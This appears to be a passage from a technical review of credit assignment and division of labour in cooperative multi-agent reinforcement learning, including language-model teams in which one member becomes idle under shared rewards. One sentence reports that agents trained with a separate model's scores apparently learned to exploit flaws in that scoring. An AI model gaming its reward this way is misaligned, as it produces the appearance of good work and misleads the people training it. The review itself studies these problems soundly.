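To make the captures more even, Grupen and colleagues first had to define fairness. They write R for the list of who earned what and Z for any attribute that should not affect performance, in this case a pursuer's identity. A team is exactly fair if

I(R; Z) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, they measured how far the distribution of captures was from an even one. With three pursuers the distance is 0 if each makes a third of the captures and about 1.58 bits if one makes them all.

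Their strict method, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same policy parameters. Swapping the positions of two pursuers then swaps their actions, so if starting positions are random, each pursuer is equally likely to make the capture. One pursuer can still make the capture in any particular chase, but captures even out over many chases. A softer version, Fair-ER, lets the pursuers have separate policies but penalises each for choosing a different heading from the one its teammates would choose in the same state. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

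With the softer method, sharing captures more equally reduced the team's capture success little or not at all until the pursuers' speed fell to 0.8. Below that, success dropped quickly under strong penalties, while weights between 0.1 and 0.5 delayed the drop until 0.7 but made captures somewhat less even. The strict method began to reduce success a little sooner, below 0.9. At these lower speeds, fixed roles were the only effective way to keep catching the evader, so forbidding them ruled out the best strategy.

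Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces team performance only slightly when agents are skilled, but substantially when they are less skilled. "Skill" here means the speed of the whole team relative to the evader, so the finding is about how hard the task is. The experiment never varied the gap between teammates. Their definition of fairness also treats maximum speed as a legitimate reason for different results, so a team could still count as fair if one pursuer made fewer captures because it was slower.

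The fairness score has another weakness: it rates a team that catches nothing as perfectly fair. Below speed 0.9, the unconstrained team's score improved, which the researchers attribute to more frequent failures. That explanation seems to conflict with their finding that the shared-reward team maintained its success rate down to 0.5. The pursuers may also have shared captures more evenly at those speeds.

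Later work suggests that a team can share work evenly without losing much performance, even when its agents differ. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) enforces an even workload among heterogeneous agents and reports that the team maintained its performance. It adjusts the weight of the fairness constraint during training, whereas in Fair-ER the designer has to choose λ by hand. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* compared two strong fairness incentives for teams of three. The team whose incentive considered only how many tasks each agent did succeeded in 42.9 percent of episodes, and its agents did 31.5, 41.9 and 26.7 percent of the tasks. The team whose incentive also considered whether tasks matched the agents' skills succeeded in only 11.3 percent, and one agent did 48.7 percent of the tasks. The more even team was also more successful, but both trained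 under a strong fairness incentive, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance a team gives up by sharing work equally.

### When differences between agents help

The model of Amir and colleagues, in which each agent divides one unit of effort among tasks, also gives a general account of when a division of labour is worth having. An inner function turns the efforts on each task into a score, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is

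ΔR = R_het − R_hom

where R_het is the highest reward when agents may distribute their effort differently and R_hom is the highest when all must distribute it in the same way.

The gain from specialising depends on the curvature of the inner and outer functions. Specialising usually helps if the inner function gives a higher score when the same total effort is spread more unequally over the agents, and gains nothing if it gives a higher score for an even spread. The maximum is an extreme case of the first kind because only the largest effort counts, as in a task that any one agent can finish. The minimum is an extreme case of the second, as in a task that everyone must do. Specialising is more useful when the outer function favours even scores across tasks. If it takes the minimum of the task scores, every task needs attention, so it helps to send agents to different ones. With four agents,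 four tasks, a maximum as the inner function and a minimum as the outer one, specialists earn 1 and identical agents earn 0.25. If the outer function is also a maximum, a single agent working on a single task earns the full reward and the rest of the team adds nothing.

The researchers tested these predictions in simulated games by comparing agents that had separate networks with agents that shared one. In a football drill, the two tasks were attending to the ball and attending to an opponent. When the reward used a maximum inside and a minimum outside, agents with separate networks earned 1.76 more reward than agents with a shared one. When it used averages in both places, the difference was 0.01. In a game where agents had to reach different goals, the advantage of separate networks shrank as agents with a shared network became able to sense each other, since they could then choose different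 goals despite having the same policy. Separate networks are one way to get a division of labour, but agents that can see enough of their teammates may not need them.

The theory assumes equally capable agents. Amir and colleagues remark that when capabilities differ, different behaviour is often trivially necessary, but a simple extension of their model shows that a capability gap can reverse the theory's advice. Suppose there are two tasks, each scored by the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team is paid the lower of the two scores. The stronger agent has 2 units of effort and the weaker one has w. If the stronger agent works alone, it puts 1 unit into each task and the team earns 1. If each agent takes one task, the team earns w, for any w up to 2. Sharing the tasks is therefore better only if the weaker agent is more than half as capable as the stronger one. Below that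 point, the stronger agent should do both tasks, and small improvements in the weaker agent don't increase the team's reward. Above it, each unit of improvement adds a unit of reward. If the team is instead paid the average of the two scores, sharing earns (2 + w)/2, which is more than 1 for any positive w.

Physical bottlenecks also affect how agents should divide the work. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, compare specialists, who do different steps of a recipe, with generalists, who each make whole soups. Their prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a job speeds up when several processors share it. For each step i, let f(i) be its share of the total time and s(i) the speed-up from a second cook. The speed-up for the whole task is then

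S = 1 / Σᵢ ( f(i) / s(i) )

Suppose half the time goes to steps that need a pot. With two pots, two generalists can double the output, so S = 2. With one pot, the second cook can speed up only the half that doesn't need a pot, and S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. The case for specialising is stronger when S is lower.

In 3,200 different *Overcooked* kitchens, pairs of cooks trained on a shared reward tended to specialise less where the predicted speed-up was larger (a correlation of −0.49). In a smaller experiment that kept every kitchen at five squares by five, the correlation was −0.67. But cooks in larger kitchens tended to specialise even when two generalists would have been more efficient in theory, probably because learning a few routes takes less exploration than learning the whole job. A division of labour that emerges from training may therefore be merely the easiest one to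 learn.

This experiment provides less evidence about one agent doing most of the work. Its measure of specialisation compares the share of each cook's actions spent on each step, regardless of how many actions the cook took. If one cook makes nine soups alone and the other makes one, both have about the same mix of actions and count as generalists. The researchers also excluded trials in which agents failed to take meaningful actions, and their model assumes that the cooks are equally capable and that working together has no overhead.

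When agents have different jobs or bodies, making them all use one policy can greatly reduce the team's reward. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues give an extreme example in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If they must all use the same policy, they do best by choosing at random, and their expected reward is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten.

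Separate policies can create a different problem if all the agents update them at once. In another of their examples, two agents earn 2 if exactly one of them acts, nothing if neither does, and −1 if both do. If both mostly hold back, each would do better by acting if the other didn't change. But if both switch together, they get the worst result. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by updating agents one after another in random order, so that each can account for the earlier changes.

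On a simulated humanoid whose body is divided among 17 agents, a standard method with a shared policy failed completely, while the new method learned to walk. On StarCraft maps where the agents were mostly alike, the two methods performed about equally well. The methods differ in both their update order and their use of shared parameters, but in a separate test on a simpler walking body, sharing parameters made the new method worse, and more so with six agents than with two. The humanoid is close to a task in which everyone must succeed, because its joints differ in role rather than ability and no small group of them can make the body walk.

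*CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies teams with real capability gaps, each trained on a single team reward. In a firefighting task, three robots with different speeds and water capacities put out two fires. In a mining task, four robots with different carrying capacities for each of two resources have to meet a quota for both, so they can use comparative advantage. With one training method, a shared policy that had to infer the robots' capabilities from its observations put out both fires in 54 percent of trials. When the researchers supplied the capabilities directly, success rose to 97 percent. In the mining task, it rose from 79 to 98 percent. With another training method, success rose from 21 to 71 percent in firefighting and from 61 to 100 percent in mining. The robots were the same in each comparison, so much of the initial shortfall came from the policy's lack of information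 about what each robot could do.

When Fu and colleagues gave each robot its own separately trained policy, the robots behaved more differently from one another but earned no more than with the researchers' shared design, which adapts one network to each robot's capabilities. In *Breaking the Mold*, Juang, Cao and colleagues (2024) report that individual performance improved by 13.2 percent and behavioural diversity by 14.9 percent when they first trained a population together and then had each agent specialise in its comparative advantage. Better individual performance may not raise a team's reward, however, because improving a weak agent may add almost nothing in a task that any member can finish.

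## Does rewarding each agent for its own contribution help?

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution reduces the noise from a stronger partner, but it may still leave a weaker agent stuck idling. The effect depends largely on how the designer measures contribution. To compare the main methods, suppose two agents attempt a task that either can finish alone. The stronger one succeeds in 95 percent of rounds and the weaker one, independently, in 50 percent. The team therefore succeeds in 1 − 0.05 × 0.50 = 97.5 percent of rounds.

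### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* is the team's result minus the result it would have had if the agent had done nothing:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here R(s, a) is the team's reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is a default action such as standing still. Agent i's choice doesn't affect the last term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls rewards aligned in this way "factored". The plain shared reward is factored too, but subtracting the last term removes some of the noise that comes from other agents' activity, according to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*.

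In the example, the stronger agent's difference reward is 0.975 − 0.50 = 0.475 and the weaker agent's is 0.975 − 0.95 = 0.025. Under the shared reward, the weaker agent would need about 460 rounds of trying and 460 of idling to distinguish their average rewards by the two-standard-error rule. If a simulator can replay each round with the weaker agent idle and the same luck for the stronger agent, the weaker agent's difference reward is 1 in the 2.5 percent of rounds where it succeeds and the stronger agent fails, and 0 in all others. By the same rule, the weaker agent would then need 156 rounds, about a third as many. But its average reward for trying is still only 0.025, because the team seldom needs it.

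Difference rewards are also hard to compute. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that they require either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and that choosing the default action can be difficult. A difference reward that compares only immediate rewards also misses earlier contributions. In the divided kitchen, the team earns its 20 points when a cook delivers the soup. The team would have earned the same if the supplier had stood still at that moment, because the onions were already in the pot, so the supplier gets no reward for providing them.

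### Counterfactual baselines

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid these problems by comparing expected returns. Their method, COMA, trains a central *critic*, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) to expect after a joint action. The agents need the critic only during training. Each agent's advantage is

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ over a′ᵢ of πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

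where τᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. The sum is the average return over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them, while everyone else's actions stay the same. If the weaker agent in the example tries in half of the rounds and the stronger one always works, this baseline is 0.9625. Trying has an advantage of +0.0125 and idling one of −0.0125.

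The researchers tested COMA on four StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. They compared it with a version that had the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline, running 35 trials of each. COMA raised the average win rate from 83 to 87 percent for three marines, from 71 to 81 for five marines and from 76 to 82 for five flying units called wraiths. For two dragoons and three zealots, the only team with different kinds of units, it raised the rate from 39 to 47 percent, about the same gain as in the other battles.

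Foerster and colleagues also prove that their baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, so on average COMA moves each policy in the same direction as the shared reward would. COMA can help a weaker agent that hasn't yet detected the benefit of its efforts, but if those efforts currently lower the team's score, the agent will still learn to idle.

The weaker agent may even learn to idle sooner with a difference reward than with the shared reward. In the earlier example, the stronger agent succeeded in 90 percent of rounds and the weaker one in 10 percent, and the weaker one ruined 5 percent of the rounds it attempted. Its difference reward for trying is 0.8645 − 0.90 = −0.0355. Detecting this loss takes about 660 rounds of each choice under the shared reward, but about 170 under a difference reward that holds the partner's random outcomes fixed. The weaker agent therefore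 has about a quarter of the time to improve enough to escape the idling trap.

### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues used against lazy agents, needs no counterfactual simulations. Its formula is

Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Each term depends only on that agent's own history hᵢ and action aᵢ. Training adjusts the terms until their sum predicts the team's return, and each agent then picks the action that maximizes its own term. In Fetch, the two terms separated the agents' contributions quite well. One agent's term rose sharply just before it dropped off an item, although the environment rewarded both agents for every delivery.

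How much credit the weaker agent receives depends on how often its partner works. Suppose the stronger agent in the first example works in a share q of rounds, independently of what the weaker one does, and the sum is the best least-squares fit to the results. The weaker agent's credit for trying rather than idling is then

0.025q + 0.50(1 − q)

This value is 0.2625 at q = 0.5 and falls to 0.025, the same as the difference reward, once the stronger agent always works. The weaker agent therefore gets a useful signal mainly while its partner is still unreliable.

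A sum cannot represent every way in which agents' efforts combine. *QMIX* (2018) replaces it with a mixing network:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Each agent can therefore choose its own best action, and together these choices form the best joint action according to Q_tot. The mixing network can also use the full state of the environment.

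QMIX can represent the first example exactly, because trying never lowers the team's chance of success. It can't represent the idling trap exactly if both agents choose at the same time. In that case, the weaker agent's effort raises the team's success rate from 0 to 9.5 percent when the stronger agent idles, but lowers it from 90 to 86.45 percent when the stronger agent works. QMIX has to rank trying above idling in both situations or in neither. It has the same problem with the climbing game, where whether action a is better than c depends on the partner's choice.

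### Shapley values

A difference reward asks how much an agent adds to a team that already has all its other members. The *Shapley value*, a concept from cooperative game theory, averages what the agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the formula as

Φᵢ = Σ over C ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

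where N is the set of all n agents, C is a group without agent i, and v(C) is what that group would achieve by itself. An agent that adds nothing to any group gets zero, agents with equal contributions get equal credit, and all the credits add up to the team's result.

Two agents can join a team in only two orders. The weaker agent adds 0.50 if it joins first and 0.025 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2625. The stronger agent adds 0.95 or 0.475, so its Shapley value is 0.7125. The two values add up to 0.975, the team's whole result, while the difference rewards add up to only 0.50. When agents complement each other, difference rewards can instead add up to more than the team earned. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a team of three where this happens, with difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3.

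The two methods diverge as the stronger agent improves, even though the weaker agent's success rate stays at 50 percent:

| Stronger agent's success rate | Team's success rate | Weaker agent's difference reward | Weaker agent's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 0.025 | 0.2625 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.2525 |

If the weaker agent succeeds alone at rate w and the stronger one at rate s, the weaker agent's difference reward is w(1 − s) and its Shapley value is w(1 − s/2). As s approaches 1, the difference reward approaches zero, but the Shapley value falls only to w/2.

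Rewarding each agent by its Shapley value can get the weaker agent out of the idling trap. On its own, the weaker agent would succeed in 9.5 percent of rounds, and its effort lowers the full team's success rate by 3.55 percentage points, so its Shapley value is (0.095 − 0.0355)/2, or about +0.03. Idling earns zero, so an agent that learned from its Shapley value would keep practising, even though this lowers the team's score for now.

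The drawback of Shapley credit is that it would also keep encouraging the weaker agent to try when the team is permanently better off if it doesn't. With a partner who succeeds 95 percent of the time, a fully trained weaker agent that ruins one round in twenty lowers the team's success rate from 95 to 94.5 percent, yet its Shapley value for trying is still about +0.43. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley credit is not factored, and using it means accepting a lower team score to keep the weaker agent participating.

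In *Shapley Q-value*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed training each agent on a Shapley-based estimate of its contribution instead of the shared reward. They build on the theory of convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. Shapley credit is stable in such games, which means that no group could earn more by leaving the team. This guarantee does not apply to a team in which either agent can finish alone, because the weaker agent adds less once the stronger one is there. The stronger agent in such a team receives 0.7125, although it could achieve 0.95 by itself.

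Exact Shapley values are expensive, too. With ten agents, each agent's value requires comparing 512 groups with and without it, so practical methods use samples or approximations. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language models, describes its credit as Shapley-based but computes it from the change in outcome when one agent is removed. That is closer to a difference reward, so a redundant agent would probably still earn little from it. The method adds this credit to a reward for the team's accuracy and one for good use of tools. (Other methods for language models adjust each agent's baseline to its ability, as in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*.)

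### When only the acting cook gets the credit

The simplest way to assign individual credit is to reward only the agent that performs the rewarded action. In Urgun and Gungor's divided kitchen, this reduced the average return from 65.6 to 0.4. They repeated the test with a reward that a language model had written and revised, which gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 when the cook put an ingredient in the pot. Giving all 6 points to the cook kept the team's total for each placement the same, but the return fell by 67.7 points on average, again to 0.4. Useful placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

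This is strong evidence against rewarding only the acting agent when the task requires cooperation. It is weaker evidence against difference rewards or Shapley values. Without the supplier there would be no soup, so a difference reward calculated over a whole episode would credit the supplier with the full value of every soup. Sharing the reward was not enough by itself either, since the cooks scored zero when they received only equal shares of the soup reward, with no bonuses for intermediate steps.

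Individual credit did better in a task that one agent can finish alone. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) trained simulated cars to provoke crashes with a self-driving car to find its weaknesses. Each car earned a point for crashing with the self-driving car and lost one for hitting another test car. The paper compared individual rewards, the sum of all the cars' rewards, and that sum plus a term based on how the other cars would have fared without the agent. Over 10,000 starting positions, the sum with the extra term clearly outperformed the plain sum but only slightly outperformed individual rewards. A car can cause a crash without help, so rewarding it only for its own crashes does little harm. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and performance varied between trained agents.

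### How many agents can share a reward

Sharing rewards can also help agents learn actions that produce rewards only for others. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, using a small world with four locations. Visiting one location makes a reward available at another but gives no reward itself. If a teammate is collecting a reward at that moment, the visiting agent receives a share and can learn that the visit is worthwhile.

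A single agent earned 25.2 percent of the highest reward possible for its team size, and a team of two earned 66.5 percent. Larger teams earned a smaller share. Their agents assigned similar values to all actions, which suggests that they had not learned which ones mattered. They also visited the unrewarded location too often and the rewarded one too rarely.

The pattern was similar in two larger games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Teams of two or four earned the most. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch. In Neural MMO, where agents had to gather both food and water, a single agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

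Radke and colleagues give each agent the average of its team's rewards. They prove that as the team grows, this average carries less information about what any one agent did. This happens because the teammates' combined results vary more relative to the effect of one agent's action. Dividing by the team's size only changes the scale. If each teammate adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the formula from the two-agent case becomes 8(n − 1)(σ/Δ)² trials for a team of n agents, so an agent in a team of ten needs nine times as many trials as an agent in a pair.

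In these experiments, each agent added to the team was also added to the environment, so crowding may explain some of the decline. All the agents had the same reward function, and the researchers varied team size rather than differences in ability.

### The success of a plain team reward

Despite these problems, agents often learn well without individual credit. Much of the evidence comes from *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained each agent with PPO on the team's reward, using a value estimate based only on its own observations. This method outperformed QMIX on three difficult StarCraft maps. Without the limit on updates, it performed poorly on all six maps they tested. Smaller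 policy changes may help because each agent's partners then change their behaviour less abruptly.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Their main version of PPO, MAPPO, adds a central value estimate that can use information from all agents, but it doesn't divide the reward among them. Its median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on all 23 StarCraft maps. The difference was usually small, but on one map, with six units against eight, MAPPO won 88.3 percent of games and QMIX won 9.4 percent. In a football drill with three attackers, MAPPO succeeded 88 percent of the time and QMIX 8 percent. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points with five players, compared with 21.3 for value decomposition.

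MAPPO may have beaten QMIX and value decomposition because PPO is a better learning algorithm than the Q-learning they rely on, so these comparisons don't show that credit assignment is useless. In a more informative comparison, which kept the algorithm fixed, COMA's baseline raised win rates by 4 to 10 points. In the peg-placing task from *COSAC*, separate advantages sped up learning, but the methods eventually reached similar rewards.

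StarCraft may also lack the hardest coordination problems. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that its battles let agents break a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. They found that their method could still fail in games that penalize agents unless they all coordinate. In both PPO studies, agents also shared network parameters on the StarCraft maps, which can help a weak unit.

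Later work has kept PPO as a standard point of comparison. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods praised for their results on StarCraft and football may do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) still calls MAPPO a strong baseline but criticises it for giving every agent the same advantage. According to *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025), MAPPO's coordination breaks down when agents join or leave, because it has to relearn who contributed what. A plain team reward is therefore a reasonable starting point for a stable team of similar agents, but less so for a team with a large capability gap.

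### Tests with unequal agents

Some of these experiments did include agents with different abilities, but they were designed to answer other questions:

| Study | Difference between the agents | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Sunehag and colleagues | In Checkers, one agent's fruit is worth ten times as much | Network design and learning method |
| Foerster and colleagues | Two kinds of unit in one of four battles | Critic and baseline |
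| Yu and colleagues | Several kinds of unit on some StarCraft maps | Learning algorithm |
| Urgun and Gungor | Each cook can reach different parts of the kitchen | Reward design and who receives the bonuses |
| Ayvaz and colleagues | None | How the cars share rewards |
| Radke and colleagues | None | Team size |

None of the six widened the capability gap between two agents in steps while keeping the task the same. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a useful design for such a test because it compares credit methods within MAPPO and generally changes only how they calculate the advantage. Its tasks include teams of similar agents and teams of different agents, though the different agents are not necessarily stronger or weaker than each other.

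Tests on agents of similar ability may also miss most of the difference between the methods. In the example where either agent can finish, the weaker agent's Shapley value is 1.5 times its difference reward when the partner succeeds half the time, and about 50 times its difference reward when the partner succeeds 99 percent of the time.

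## Do language models trained as a team end up relying on one member?

They can, even when every member runs on the same weights. In the clearest case, two members took turns at a problem either could solve, and training led one of them to stop contributing. Larger teams that worked in parallel against a deadline also developed a central member, but the others kept contributing.

### One reward for every message

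Most of these teams learn by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no separate network to estimate the expected return. The team attempts the same problem N times, and attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards. Suppose a team attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.

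Every message in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whichever agent wrote it. If one agent solves the problem while the other sends a blank message, training reinforces the blank message with the same +1.73 as the solution. Over many attempts, blank messages become rarer if they make the team fail more often, but the reward doesn't discourage them if the partner succeeds about as often without the other agent's help.

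### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

The lazy agent that Zhang and colleagues described was the reasoner in a pair trained with a method called ReMA. It was meant to carry out a planner's steps. To measure a message's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed.

During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoner had begun sending blank messages, or copying and summarising what the planner had written.

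In one example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2520. The reasoner left its first turn blank and then gave 2520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1260. In a team trained with the researchers' own method, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoner found both L and E. The lazy reasoner was no less capable than the planner, but because it left its first turn blank, nobody checked the planner's work.

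The ReMA team's MATH500 score fell from 75.0 to 74.4 percent during training. It rose to 75.6 when the instructions told the reasoner never to give trivial replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. These three scores are too close to mean much, because 0.6 points is only three problems. Even with the new instructions, the reasoner had less influence than before training. The researchers' own method scored 78.4.

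A comparison with a single trained agent gives better evidence that ReMA's teamwork was failing. These are average scores over seven maths benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Two roles, untrained | Two roles, ReMA | One agent, GRPO | Two roles, the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

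ReMA training did improve the team's average, but at every size the team did worse than one agent trained alone.

### Do short exchanges cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the laziness to a term that divides the weight of each turn by T, the number of turns in the exchange, to stop long exchanges from dominating the update. For the same advantage, a turn in a two-turn exchange counts three times as much as a turn in a six-turn exchange. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied messages tended to have fewer turns, so training reinforced them more strongly when they succeeded.

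By the researchers' own formula, a smaller T makes the penalty for failure larger, which contradicts their argument that the factor also favours short failed exchanges by penalising them less. Suppose four attempts take two turns and four take six, and half of each kind succeed. The advantages are then +1 for success and −1 for failure. In the short exchanges, each success pushes the opening turn up by ½ and each failure pushes it down by ½, so the total is zero. The long exchanges also cancel out, so in this case the factor favours neither length.

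If three of the short exchanges succeed and only one of the long ones does, the total is +1 for the short exchanges and −0.33 for the long ones. If the short exchanges succeed less often than the long ones, the factor makes the short ones decline faster instead. The factor therefore encourages laziness only if lazy exchanges already succeed more often than others. That may be common early in training, since a planner that finds the solution immediately leaves the reasoner little to do.

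To fix this, the researchers remove the factor and add two rewards. The first rewards a message for its influence, measured by how much hiding it changes the probability of the next message. Because a single estimate depends heavily on wording, they average estimates over similar messages from other attempts, an idea loosely based on Shapley values. The second rewards the reasoner for discarding its earlier work and starting again if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more probable, or an incorrect one less probable.

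Tests that left out one part of the remedy at a time suggest that the 1/T factor was not the main problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3 with the full remedy, 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 with the 1/T factor left in and 45.3 without the credit for influence. It scored 42.6 with ReMA. These scores measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how lazy the reasoner was in each version. The full remedy also included supervised training on examples of restarts, which may explain some of its lead.

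Influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a confident mistake can also change what the partner writes next. The method relies on the outcome reward to discourage such mistakes. Judging the quality of each turn directly worked worse. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate model's scores to ReMA, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They suspect the agents had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

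### One baseline for agents with different jobs

ReMA's two roles take the same number of turns. In many other teams, some agents act more often than others, and a shared baseline can distort their training even though they all receive the same reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem and tested a remedy in *Dr. MAS*. One of their teams answers questions with three agents. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply.

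Let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over agent k's own turns, so an attempt in which it acts three times counts three times. Apart from a correction that is usually small, the average squared size of the agent's gradient is proportional to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

If an agent acts equally often in every attempt, μₖ = μ and σₖ = σ, and the factor is 1. Now suppose the team makes five attempts and four succeed, so μ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.16. The verifier calls the search agent once in one of the successful attempts and three times in the failed one. For the search agent, μₖ is 0.25 and σₖ² is 0.1875, so the factor is

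(0.1875 + 0.3025) / 0.16 ≈ 3.06

Its gradients are then typically about 1.75 times as large as they should be. Feng and colleagues repeatedly saw such spikes during training, with the largest in the search agent.

The common baseline also affects which behaviour training discourages. In this example, the search in the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each search in the failed attempt has −2, for an average of −1.375. Training therefore discourages most of what the search agent did, although the verifier may have called it three times because the attempt was already going badly. Using each agent's own mean and standard deviation fixes this. The successful search then gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the average is zero.

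Separate baselines raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four maths settings and 5.3 points across four search settings. (The paper's headline figures of 5.6 and 15.2 percent are relative gains.) Most of the search gain came from one setting, where three 7-billion-parameter models had separate weights. With the common baseline, that team learned to stop calling its search agent and scored 28.0, while a single agent trained alone scored 42.1. With separate baselines, the team scored 43.8. The average gain in the other three search settings was only 1.8 points.

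The team that stopped searching had dropped a useful member that was as large as its teammates. As with ReMA, this happened because of how training turned the shared reward into advantages, and it did not require a capability gap.

### Mixing larger and smaller models

Feng and colleagues also trained a team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 3-billion-parameter search and answer agents from another model family. It performed almost as well as a team of only 7-billion-parameter models, cost 41.8 percent less to run and responded 31.6 percent faster. This suggests that weaker members can do useful work under a stronger coordinator.

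That comparison involved only two teams, both trained with separate baselines, so it can't show whether a capability gap makes a common baseline more harmful. It also doesn't show that the strongest model should always coordinate. In the web-research test by Hwang and colleagues, which kept the models' weights fixed, the strong model helped most when it did the browsing.

### Nine agents and one advantage

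Avalon-M1, with its CEO and up to eight specialists, is the most ambitious of these experiments. Zarov and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter model and let the agents share files and talk on a message board. They used the simplest form of credit, giving every word that any agent writes the same advantage, regardless of what each agent contributed.

Avalon-M1's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 training steps on 147 kinds of task. This average includes runs in which the model worked alone, so part of the increase is ordinary single-agent improvement. After training, teams with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Nemotron 3 Super, which another company built from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower as a team than alone. That suggests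 the training improved Avalon-M1's teamwork, though Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron's lower team score may be due to unfamiliar tools.

The teams became more hierarchical as they trained. On software-building tasks, "lead" roles grew from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. The share of opening plans that gave each specialist its own component to write fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share in which one agent wrote the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent. By the end, one member reviewed another's work in 67 percent of teams, up from 40 percent, and specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in nearly 60 percent, up from 10 percent.

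These teams did come to rely more on one member, the lead. It made twice as many production calls (uses of tools to do the work itself) as each of the other specialists, and the others read its record of work 15 times as often as they read one another's. But in a team of eight specialists, the lead still made only two in nine of the specialists' production calls, or 22 percent. That is far from doing most of the work, and the testers and reviewers had work of their own.

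### Did the team need all its members?

Zarov and colleagues don't give a rate of idle members in their main analysis, so the evidence on redundancy is indirect. The best of it is how scores changed with the number of specialists the CEO could hire:

| Benchmark | Alone | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
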